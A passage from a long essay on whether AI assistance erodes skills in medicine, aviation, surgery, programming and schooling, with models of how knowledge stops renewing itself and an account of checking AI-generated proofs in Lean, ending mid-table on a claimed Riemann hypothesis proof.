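The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

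The percentages in the table measure different things. The Polish figures cover adenomas of any size, which a laboratory has to confirm. The Norwegian figures cover growths at least 5 millimetres across, as estimated by the doctor during the examination. If AI makes doctors overlook mainly tiny growths, the Norwegian figures would hardly show it. Missing tiny growths would matter less for patients than missing larger ones, but it would still be a loss of skill.

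The two studies also tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were working without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software, so using it did little to erode their skills. The software did not help them find more, and some of the doctors disliked its sound signal.

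The Norwegian trial also cannot rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval would mean a fall of about five percentage points from the starting rate of 28.3 per cent. The less experienced group's results are even harder to interpret. Pedersen and colleagues had calculated that they needed 688 examinations per group in each phase, but this group did only 476 in the last one, and three of its seven members did 25 or fewer. These doctors were also still learning, and ordinary improvement over the average of 17 months between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss.

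A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors at a single Japanese centre for three years, with AI installed in half of the examination rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number of similar patients examined without it, and kept a running tally of the doctors' successes to see whether they were improving. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent continued to improve in unaided examinations, while the others stayed about the same.

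These doctors alternated between aided and unaided work throughout, as the Polish ones did, and their unaided detection did not decline. So the explanation that deskilling appears only while doctors are still using AI does not account for all the evidence. But the doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, and nobody assigned the patients at random.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out another oddity in the Japanese data. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of the patients they examined without AI but in only 0.7 per cent of those they examined with it. They suspect that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answers that the numbers are small (31 cancers against 16) and that these cancers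 averaged about two centimetres across, too large for AI help to matter much. The team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. That is plausible, but it makes the study less reassuring about skill, because doctors will find more growths in sicker patients however carefully they look.

The colonoscopy studies suggest only that AI may lead some experienced doctors to look less carefully when they work without it. There is no good evidence yet that they lose the ability to look carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, ranks the Polish result as a "signal", which is about right. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in a random order.

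### From polyps to proofs

None of these studies tested scientists doing research. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues could cite only self-reports and industry telemetry (data that companies collect automatically about code) for software engineers, and they described the causal evidence as still pending. A randomised trial by Anthropic tested 52 software engineers, but it measured what they learned from a coding task, not whether they had lost existing skills. Claims that AI is deskilling researchers therefore have to rest largely on analogy.

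The analogy between researchers and doctors or pilots is weakest when it comes to measuring skill. A doctor looks for adenomas hundreds of times a year, and a laboratory confirms within days whether a growth was one. A pilot's approach takes minutes, and an examiner can record every deviation in speed or height. Research judgment means choosing a problem, sensing that an approach is hopeless, or deciding that an odd result deserves another month. A mathematician may make only a few such choices in a year, and it can take a decade to find out whether they were good.

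A fall in researchers' judgment as large as the one in Poland could go unmeasured for a very long time. In the Norwegian study, Pedersen and colleagues needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 30 to 35 per cent. A department of fifty people who each wrote three papers a year would take more than four years to produce 688 papers. Those papers would also differ far more than colonoscopies do, and nobody could mark them simply as successes or failures.

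Research may also be more vulnerable than colonoscopy, because researchers delegate more of the work. The software in Poland marked growths on a screen while the doctor still steered the camera and watched the image. When Khanna, Putterman and Song worked on the spanning-tree problem, the model produced the main ideas. A researcher who works that way for years is less like the doctors than the accountants, whose system did whole tasks for them. The skills at stake also resemble those Casner's pilots struggled with, such as keeping a complicated picture in mind and noticing that something has gone wrong.

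How much people rely on AI in open-ended work can differ from how much it could help them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through difficult diagnoses. Doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76 per cent, those without it scored 74, and the model alone scored 92. The doctors evidently didn't defer to the model, even when doing so would have improved their scores. Experts who treat AI as one more opinion may keep their skills for longer, though these doctors gave up most of the benefit. Mathematicians probably won't hold back in the same way now that models solve problems that they cannot.

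Other features of research make the danger smaller. A pilot may have to take over an aircraft within seconds, but a mathematician who loses access to a model can spend months relearning an old technique from the literature. Checking and simplifying a model's argument also takes much more thought than watching an autopilot. If engagement is what preserved some pilots' mental skills, people who rework machine proofs in detail should keep more of their skills than people who only read the abstract and the Lean certificate. Some of the loss may also reflect a change in the job. A mathematician may find fewer proofs but become better at choosing questions and explaining answers, and a test of proof-finding alone would miss that improvement.

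Bainbridge's original irony may still apply. If models take the problems they can solve, people will be left with the ones models have failed to solve. Mathematicians used to prepare for problems that hard by solving easier ones. Airlines can keep pilots in practice by scheduling simulator time, but a math problem that is easy to schedule and score has usually been solved already. A department could give its members unfamiliar problems each year to solve without AI, and compare the results over time. That would give it some warning if its members were getting worse at finding proofs, but very little if they were getting worse at deciding what was worth proving.

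## How newcomers learn when routine research is automated

Most of the doctors and pilots in these studies had learned their skills before they had automation. Newcomers to research still have to learn theirs, and they do much of that learning through chores that senior researchers are glad to hand over.

Suppose a doctoral student cleaning measurements finds forty impossibly high readings, all from one afternoon, and works out that someone had knocked the sensor. A program could have removed the bad readings, but the student now knows how that instrument fails and may recognise the same fault later, when its effects could more easily be mistaken for a discovery. Students also learn from other chores. Reproducing a published result shows them what papers leave out. A student debugging a simulation has to know roughly what it should have produced. Drafting a paper often exposes a gap in the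 argument that nobody noticed in conversation.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people acquire skill by attempting, failing and revising. Mathematicians spend years on exercises and failed attempts, and a student whose job is to read a model's proofs would get much less of that practice. The paper's claim that nobody learns to prove theorems by reading finished proofs is a little too strong, since mathematicians also learn a lot from reading them.

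### Surgical trainees and robots

Surgery went through a similar change when hospitals began using robots. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, spent two years comparing robotic with traditional surgery at five hospital sites and interviewed surgeons and trainees at thirteen teaching hospitals. He published the results as *Shadow Learning* in 2019. DeBardeleben cites his later book, *The Skill Code*, as a warning for science.

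In open surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant, so trainees learn by helping. They hold back tissue, then stitch, then do larger parts of the operation. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control all the instruments from a console. The trainee's help becomes optional, and letting a slower beginner take over adds time and risk for the patient. Trainees in robotic surgery therefore spent much of their time watching, and Beane found that only a minority became competent.

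Those who succeeded did so partly by bypassing the official programme. They specialised in robotics early, which weakened their general training. They also practised on simulators, studied videos, and found chances to operate with little supervision. Beane called this "shadow learning".

Surgical training depended on surgeons needing help, so it shrank when they needed less, even though no hospital had decided to stop training surgeons. An AI agent can make a doctoral student optional in the same way. Unlike surgical trainees, students can practise on old data or solved problems without endangering anyone, but they still need a reason to spend months doing so and someone to tell them when their judgment is poor.

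### Learning a new tool with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less from a task when AI helps them. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half could consult an AI assistant, which would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

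The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about debugging. People working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

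They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
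| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the experiment shows that experienced programmers can fail to learn a new tool, which is a narrower problem than never learning to program. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered later.

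### Giving up sooner

Learning to do research also takes persistence, because most attempts fail. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants who had been given the assistant solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

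Part of that gap came from a design flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could qualify by copying answers. In the second experiment they screened people before giving them AI, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, while the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, participants again scored lower (76 against 89 per cent) and skipped more (8 against 1 per cent) after using AI.

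In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Those who had ignored the AI solved 89 per cent, well above the control group's 77 per cent, although neither group had any help. The groups probably differed from the start in ways that three easy screening questions did not pick up.

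The participants received a flat fee and had just lost a tool that made the work easy, so some may have skipped problems out of annoyance. Liu and colleagues also tested them immediately, so the experiments are better evidence of reduced effort than of lasting damage to skill.

### Two years of homework

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 secondary students in one county in central China. They asked the students when they had started using AI, then compared how each user's marks changed after that date with changes among students who never started.

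Homework scores rose by 18 per cent after students began using AI, and the time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. But scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent within six months. Entrance exam scores fell by 24 per cent for high school and 18 per cent for college, but those losses took about two years to reach full size, so a trial lasting an afternoon would miss most of the effect.

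About four in five AI users finished their homework faster than even the fastest students without AI, got good marks on it, and did badly in exams. They were presumably having AI do the work. Users who spent as long on homework as other students did only slightly worse in exams. The Decoder reports that heavier use also went with larger losses, from about 5 per cent for students who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30 per cent for those who used it for five hours or more.

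Nobody assigned these students to use AI, however. A teenager who loses interest in school may start copying homework from a chatbot and also stop revising, and this method would attribute the whole decline to AI. The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. The fall in monthly scores is 1.4 standard deviations, or roughly half that when measured against the spread of marks in a single subject. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a review of 747 randomised trials in education whose median effect was 0.1 standard deviations. AI probably harmed many of these students' learning, but perhaps by much less than 20 per cent.

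The loss after five months of use also shrank from around 25 per cent in early 2023 to around 16 per cent by June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers are adapting.

### Tutors and calculators

Other trials found that people learn more with AI. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with a physics class at Harvard. Each of the 194 students studied one topic with the tutor and another in class, and they learned more in less time with the tutor. The class was a demanding comparison, since students worked on problems together and got feedback from experienced teachers. But the tutor also had guidance that an ordinary chatbot lacks. KQED reports that Kestin had given it the feedback he planned to use in class and instructions to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer.

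Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use ordinary ChatGPT. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though chance could explain a difference that small. Contractor and Reyes also reviewed fourteen other experiments, which found a modest benefit on average.

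Everyone in Contractor and Reyes's experiment had the same amount of time and used most of it. When AI reduced the writing students had to do, they spent longer reading and searching. The Chinese students could stop once they finished their homework, and evidently many did. The two results are compatible, and Contractor and Reyes say theirs does not imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. A doctoral student under pressure to publish is probably closer to the Chinese students, because someone who finishes an analysis in a day instead of a month usually starts another.

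There is also a little evidence on manual skills. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies of simulated surgery, with 268 participants in all. Experts rated trainees taught by AI slightly higher than those taught by human instructors, but this evidence is of low certainty.

Similar worries about pocket calculators turned out to be mostly wrong. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 later studies also found no general harm. In those classrooms, teachers still taught arithmetic, and pupils still had to decide which calculation a problem needed. A language model can also make that decision,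 so the calculator studies are only mildly reassuring about AI.

### Who makes the first attempt

The best evidence on what makes help educational comes from experiments that gave people the same AI and varied how they could use it. Bastani and colleagues ran one with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved the students' maths practice by 48 per cent but lowered their later exam scores by 17 per cent, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports that a version built to give hints avoided most of the harm. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered how learners used AI, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four of them, the learners did better afterwards than people who had used the same tool freely.

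How long people think before asking for help may matter more than how often they ask. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 adults worked on logic puzzles and some could buy hints. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more, while the number of hints they bought was not clearly related to improvement. This is a correlation, but it fits the other results. Learners seem to benefit from AI when they have first made their own attempt to compare with its answer.

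Making use of a finished answer may also require some expertise. In a study by Autor and colleagues that Contractor and Reyes describe, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Presumably, senior lawyers can see why a draft is good, which junior lawyers may not yet be able to do. If research works the same way, AI could widen the gap between people who already have judgment and people trying to acquire it.

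A supervisor may not notice that a newcomer who relies on AI isn't learning. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, describe a trainee doctor whose AI-written patient note was flawless, but who struggled to explain its reasoning. They also discuss "mis-skilling", in which people acquire a flawed skill that passes for real learning. In one experiment they cite, medical students who read misleading AI explanations made worse diagnoses than students given no explanation.

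Kestin could prepare feedback for his tutor because he knew the answers, but nobody can do that for an open research question. However, a model that has just solved one could withhold its solution and give a student hints instead. None of the findings, good or bad, come from studies that followed research students through a doctorate, so we don't know whether this would produce better researchers.

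### Fewer first jobs

Newcomers also need someone to hire them. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. DeBardeleben cites more recent payroll data in which the gap has widened, mainly because firms are hiring fewer young people. In those data, the gap is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

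Economists disagree about the cause. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and a hiring freeze hurts people without jobs most. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they left out technology firms and compared workers within the same firm. A general slump in technology is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, but other changes that affected junior staff in particular could still have contributed. Researchers present the newer figures as descriptive, not as proof that AI caused the gap.

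These figures cover few of the people who are learning to do research. Doctoral places depend on grants and university budgets, and several American universities cut admissions in 2025 because federal funding had become uncertain. A further fall would therefore be weak evidence that AI was replacing students. The number of places also does not show what students do, since a department could admit as many as ever and give AI agents all the work that students learn from.

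### The supervisor's choice

Suppose an analysis would take a student three months and an AI agent one day. Before agents, a supervisor who needed the analysis had to assign it to someone, so training a student on it took little extra time or effort. With an agent available, training the student means waiting three months for a result the laboratory could have tomorrow, and a rival group may publish first. The supervisor also has to spend hours correcting mistakes the agent would not have made.

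The supervisor bears most of the burden of training a student, but much of the benefit goes elsewhere, because students usually leave after a few years and take their skills with them. Even a supervisor who cares about training can have good reason to give the task to the agent every time. In practice, someone has to support training deliberately, whether by funding it from a grant or a department's budget or by accepting slower publication.

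Newcomers need not do every routine task themselves. Cleaning datasets teaches a student a lot at first but very little by the fortieth, so the agent could take over once the student has stopped learning from it. DeBardeleben mentions Richard Mitchell's proposal, based on aviation and nuclear control, to build "manual gates" into automated work, which are points where people do the task themselves to stay in practice. Beginners would need these gates early, on tasks they cannot yet do.

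The supervisor could also have both the agent and the student do the analysis. The agent's version goes into the paper so that publication isn't delayed, and the student works separately and then explains any differences. The laboratory still pays for the student's three months, but it gets an independent check on the agent as well as a better-trained student.

The student may find it hard, though, not to look at the agent's answer. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, even after the researchers made the rule stricter. Their task was short, whereas a doctoral student would have to hold out for three months with the agent's answer already available.

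## Models of when a body of knowledge stops renewing itself

A field can absorb a few supervisors who give every analysis to an AI agent. If most supervisors do so for decades, too few skilled people may be left to train the next generation. Mathematical models from anthropology and economics describe how that could happen. Nobody has fitted the three models below to data on researchers, so they can't predict when a field will decline, but they help show which quantities matter.

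### Copying the best practitioner

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, tried to explain why Tasmania's toolkit became so simple. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these became rarer and cruder from about 8,000 years ago and eventually disappeared.

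In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better through luck or experiment. The typical shortfall is α, the spread of outcomes is β, and the number of learners is N.

Larger groups contain more exceptional people, so the best of N people is on average β × ln N above the group's average (ln is the natural logarithm). The average copy falls short of that best person by α − εβ, where ε is about 0.577. This is slightly less than α because a few lucky copies pull up the average. Subtracting the shortfall from the best person's lead gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

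change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which happens when ln N = α/β − ε. The smallest group that can maintain the skill is therefore:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

If α/β is 7, the threshold is about 616 learners. A field of 1,000 learners gains 0.49β in skill per generation, while a field of 400 loses 0.43β. The threshold rises steeply with the difficulty of the skill, from about 83 learners when α/β is 5 to about 1,670 when it is 8.

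Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a given craft. On his account, that was enough for simple skills but not for the hardest ones, which would explain why stone tools improved slightly while bone tools vanished. It would also explain why nobody brought the lost skills back for good, because even if an inventor rediscovered one, the next generation's copies would again be worse on average.

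Critics dispute both the model and the history. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) point out that people in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents, and that there is no good evidence that any ancient population copied the best practitioner. In simulations, group size had no effect on skill when learners copied only a parent or did whatever most people did. Henrich had calculated that some learning from parents would slow the change without moving the threshold, but his result still requires people to copy the best practitioner sometimes. Vaesen and colleagues add that a group with fewer gifted learners can compensate by practising more.

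Other archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave up some tools because they didn't need them in their climate. Henrich replies, fairly convincingly, that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similarly cold, wet place and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

Laboratory experiments have given mixed results. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of different sizes play a computer game with a simple task and a complex one. Larger groups lost less knowledge and improved their designs more often. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and colleagues had 543 people make paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew further over the generations only when people saw a single predecessor's planes, perhaps because several designs were too much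 to keep in mind. Population size may still help in ways that don't depend on copying the best design. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, argue that larger populations have more inventors and are less likely to lose a skill by chance.

The model fits research better than it fits Tasmania in one respect, because doctoral students do seek out leading supervisors. But many specialities have survived with only a few dozen people. In the model, a group of 50 can maintain a skill only if α/β is below about 4.5, so either papers and textbooks keep copying losses low or the formula leaves out something important. The threshold of 616 is therefore only an illustration and is unsuitable as a department's staffing target.

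### Why experts give up apprentices

Henrich takes the number of learners as given. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models whom they learn from and why the best experts may take on too few learners.

People in Ide's model work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert runs one project, in which machines do some of the routine tasks and novices do the rest. A novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert they work for. Since each expert needs more than one novice, there are too few novices to go round, and the least skilled experts hire nobody. The others each train several successors, so average skill rises. In the long run, output is multiplied in each period by:

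growth factor = (novices per expert)^θ

The exponent θ, between 0 and 1, is larger when exceptional experts are more common. With only one novice per expert, the factor is 1 and growth stops.

Training with a leading expert greatly raises a novice's later earnings, but the novice has no savings and can't borrow against know-how that a lender can neither verify nor repossess. The novice can pay for the training only by accepting a lower wage, and wages can't fall below zero. The best experts already pay novices nothing and still have more applicants than places. When such an expert replaces a novice with a machine, the expert loses the novice's work but none of the future income the training would have produced, because the novice had no way to offer a share of it. The expert therefore ignores that lost income when deciding whether to automate.

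The displaced novices find places with weaker experts, learn less, and later become weaker mentors. Ide's worked example starts with 1.7 novices per expert and θ at 0.5, so output grows by about 30 per cent per period. A new machine then cuts the number of novices per expert to 1.2. Output jumps to 68 per cent above what it would have been without the machine, but growth falls to just under 10 per cent. After three periods the gain has gone, and after four, output is 16 per cent below that baseline. Ide's discount rate suggests that a period is about ten years. Every novice has a job throughout, so the problem would not appear in employment figures.

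These numbers are illustrative, and the result can reverse. If machines save experts enough supervision time, the best experts can run more projects and take on more novices in total, which speeds up growth. Technologies that create new tasks for novices also help, and automating tasks that teach them nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence on junior hiring fits displacement better, but that evidence doesn't show where the affected people went.

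Ide cites a 2006 study by Paul Oyer, which found that economists who finished their training in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. This is some evidence that the first workplace shapes a career, though a lower-ranked university may also simply leave less time for research.

Doctoral training resembles Ide's apprenticeships fairly closely. Students accept low pay to work with a leading scientist, and universities rarely let them pay the scientist for the training. But growth in the basic model comes from spreading skills that the best experts already have. The model doesn't allow a student to surpass a supervisor, which is a serious omission in a model of research.

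### When good advice discourages study

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who stop learning because they no longer need to. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Someone who studies a case learns about it and also adds a little to shared general knowledge. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug, for instance, mainly wants to get a system working again. Explaining the bug publicly would help many others but bring the engineer little reward.

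AI in the basic model gives advice about particular cases and adds nothing to general knowledge. The advice makes studying less worthwhile. General knowledge makes it more worthwhile, because facts about a case are useless to someone who can't interpret them. If X is the precision of shared knowledge, H is what human effort adds, and D is how fast the world changes, then:

1 / (next period's X) = 1 / (X + H) + D

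More accurate advice reduces H, so shared knowledge settles at a lower level. Each person's choice is sensible, but together these choices leave later generations with less knowledge to build on. Up to a point, the better advice is worth this loss, but further accuracy makes people worse off in the long run.

Whether knowledge collapses depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. When shared knowledge (X) is very low, the effort needed to maintain it falls with the square of X, so halving X cuts the effort needed to a quarter. The reward for effort also falls, roughly with the square root of X. Suppose people cut their effort by 6 per cent when the reward falls by 1 per cent. Halving X then cuts actual effort to an eighth, which is too little to maintain the remaining knowledge, and X falls towards zero. If they cut their effort by only 2 per cent instead, halving X halves actual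 effort, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers.

If the response is above 4 per cent, a society that starts with little shared knowledge loses it all, while one that starts with enough keeps it as long as AI advice stays below a certain accuracy. Above that accuracy, shared knowledge collapses regardless of its starting level. If the response is below 4 per cent, shared knowledge does not collapse in this way, although better advice still reduces it.

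*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out in its critique of the model that nobody has measured this response. The Chinese students responded to using AI by spending less time on homework, but their records don't show how much the reward for studying had changed. The critique also mentions a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The decline fits the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that programmers' shared knowledge is shrinking, since some of the missing posts may have been questions that the site had already answered.

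In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects to the assumptions in Acemoglu and colleagues' model that everyone in a generation is identical and makes the same choice, and that generations don't overlap. This matters a good deal for research, because some mathematicians would work on problems whatever the reward, and even a small, steady contribution from them would remove the zero-knowledge trap. Acemoglu and colleagues note that minimum training requirements, such as those in medicine, make effort less sensitive to incentives. Their model also assumes that people get nothing for adding to shared knowledge, whereas researchers win jobs and reputations by publishing, so it probably describes doctors and programmers better than professors.

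### What would prevent decline

| Model | When decline sets in | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Henrich | Too few learners for the difficulty of the skill | More learners, better teaching, more varied attempts |
| Ide | The best experts train too few novices (growth slows, and stops at one each) | Paying for places with the best experts |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Accurate advice and a strong response to incentives | Better sharing of what people learn, or less accurate advice |

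In Henrich's model, a small improvement in teaching can do as much as recruiting many more learners. The field of 400 could reach the threshold by finding another 216 learners or by reducing its typical copying loss by a little over 6 per cent. AI might improve teaching by explaining experts' methods. But it could also make people's attempts more alike, and the model depends on variety. If everyone consulted the same system and β shrank by a tenth, the threshold would rise from 616 to about 1,340. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and co-workers in which essays written with ChatGPT were much more alike than those written without it, so research could well become more uniform too.

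Ide suggests supporting junior positions that offer high-quality mentoring, funding residency-style training, or taxing some uses of entry-level automation. A general subsidy for hiring juniors would not address the problem he describes, because it could place them with mediocre mentors. A funder could apply the same idea by paying leading laboratories specifically for the students they train.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting the accuracy of AI advice, after a temporary ban if shared knowledge has already fallen too far. It is hard to imagine a regulator deliberately making medical advice worse, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls the remedy politically infeasible. Setting the limit would also be risky. When people can pool their knowledge very widely, the best level of accuracy in the collapse-prone version of the model is more than 80 per cent of the level that causes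 collapse. A regulator who overestimated the best level by a quarter could therefore cause the collapse that the limit was meant to prevent.

Better sharing of what people learn has no such drawback in the model, but using AI to do the sharing might. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that an AI system that pools people's knowledge can't reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly. They also find that replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes learning worse in at least one area. That is an argument for each research field to keep its own system.

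### If AI supplies the new knowledge

All three models, at least in their basic form, treat people as the source of new knowledge or skill. That is no longer true in mathematics, as Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated. They consider their basic assumption reasonable where checking is slow or costly, as it still is in much of medicine and laboratory science. They also develop a version of their model in which AI produces some general knowledge itself, and give formal proof checking as an example of where this is possible.

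In that version, the zero-knowledge trap disappears. More accurate AI advice still discourages study, but AI discoveries encourage it by giving people more general knowledge to apply to their own cases. If AI discovers enough, shared knowledge can approach its maximum with hardly any human contribution. If its advice also becomes nearly perfect, people have almost no reason to study, so human effort can vanish while shared knowledge stays high. AI discoveries encourage study only if people can use them, which is hard with a proof that nobody understands.

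Henrich's threshold also disappears if learners can copy a machine that is better than any person. The average learner then ends up α − εβ below the machine, however small the field is. That gap would persist, but people's skill would not keep declining, and it would rise as the machine improved. This requires that people keep trying to learn and that they can copy the machine's skill. If they see only finished proofs, the copying loss could be so large that they would learn more from one another, and the size of the field would matter again.

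Ide leaves open what happens if AI can teach tacit knowledge or speed up innovation. An AI tutor as good as the best mentor would end the shortage of good mentors, because every novice could have one. An AI that only did the experts' work would keep output growing without training anybody. Even then, Ide expects people to need human judgment to decide when AI output is reliable. But the best experts would still have no financial reason to consider the future value of that judgment when choosing between a student and a machine.

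## Checking AI proofs by computer

People can use a proof assistant to check an AI's proof without following the argument. Most mathematicians who use one choose Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define a whole number n as even if there is a whole number k such that n = 2 × k. Then they state the theorem that for any whole numbers m and n, if both are even, so is m + n. Finally, they prove it. Because m and n are even, m = 2 × a and n = 2 × b for some whole numbers a and b. So m + n = 2 × (a + b), and a + b is the k that the definition requires.

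In Lean, definitions, statements and proofs are all code. A proof can also use earlier results by name, so nobody has to prove the rules of arithmetic again. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

Users can write short commands, which Lean expands into elementary steps. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the proof above used a × b for k instead of a + b, the equation would not hold in general and the kernel would reject the proof. As Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, users have to trust the kernel but not whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

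Checking a proof takes no insight, because the proof already contains every choice that required it. Finding two factors of 8,633 may take dozens of attempts, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, adds that once the statement is right, the proof's contents hardly matter as long as a proof exists.

### The Riemann hypothesis

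The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that every point where the function equals zero, apart from a known set of "trivial" zeros, lies on the line of complex numbers whose real part is ½. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code instead of a conventional paper. A prose version had run past 250,000 pages, so no referee could have read the argument in a reasonable time. Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of it himself.

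The Lean and Mathlib communities nevertheless certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published on his Xena blog nine days earlier, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

| Criterion | What it rules out | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is right | A valid proof of some other theorem | Experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted the definition in Mathlib |
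| The code compiles | Code that fails to build, leaving no complete proof to check | Dozens of people, who all produced the same exported proof |
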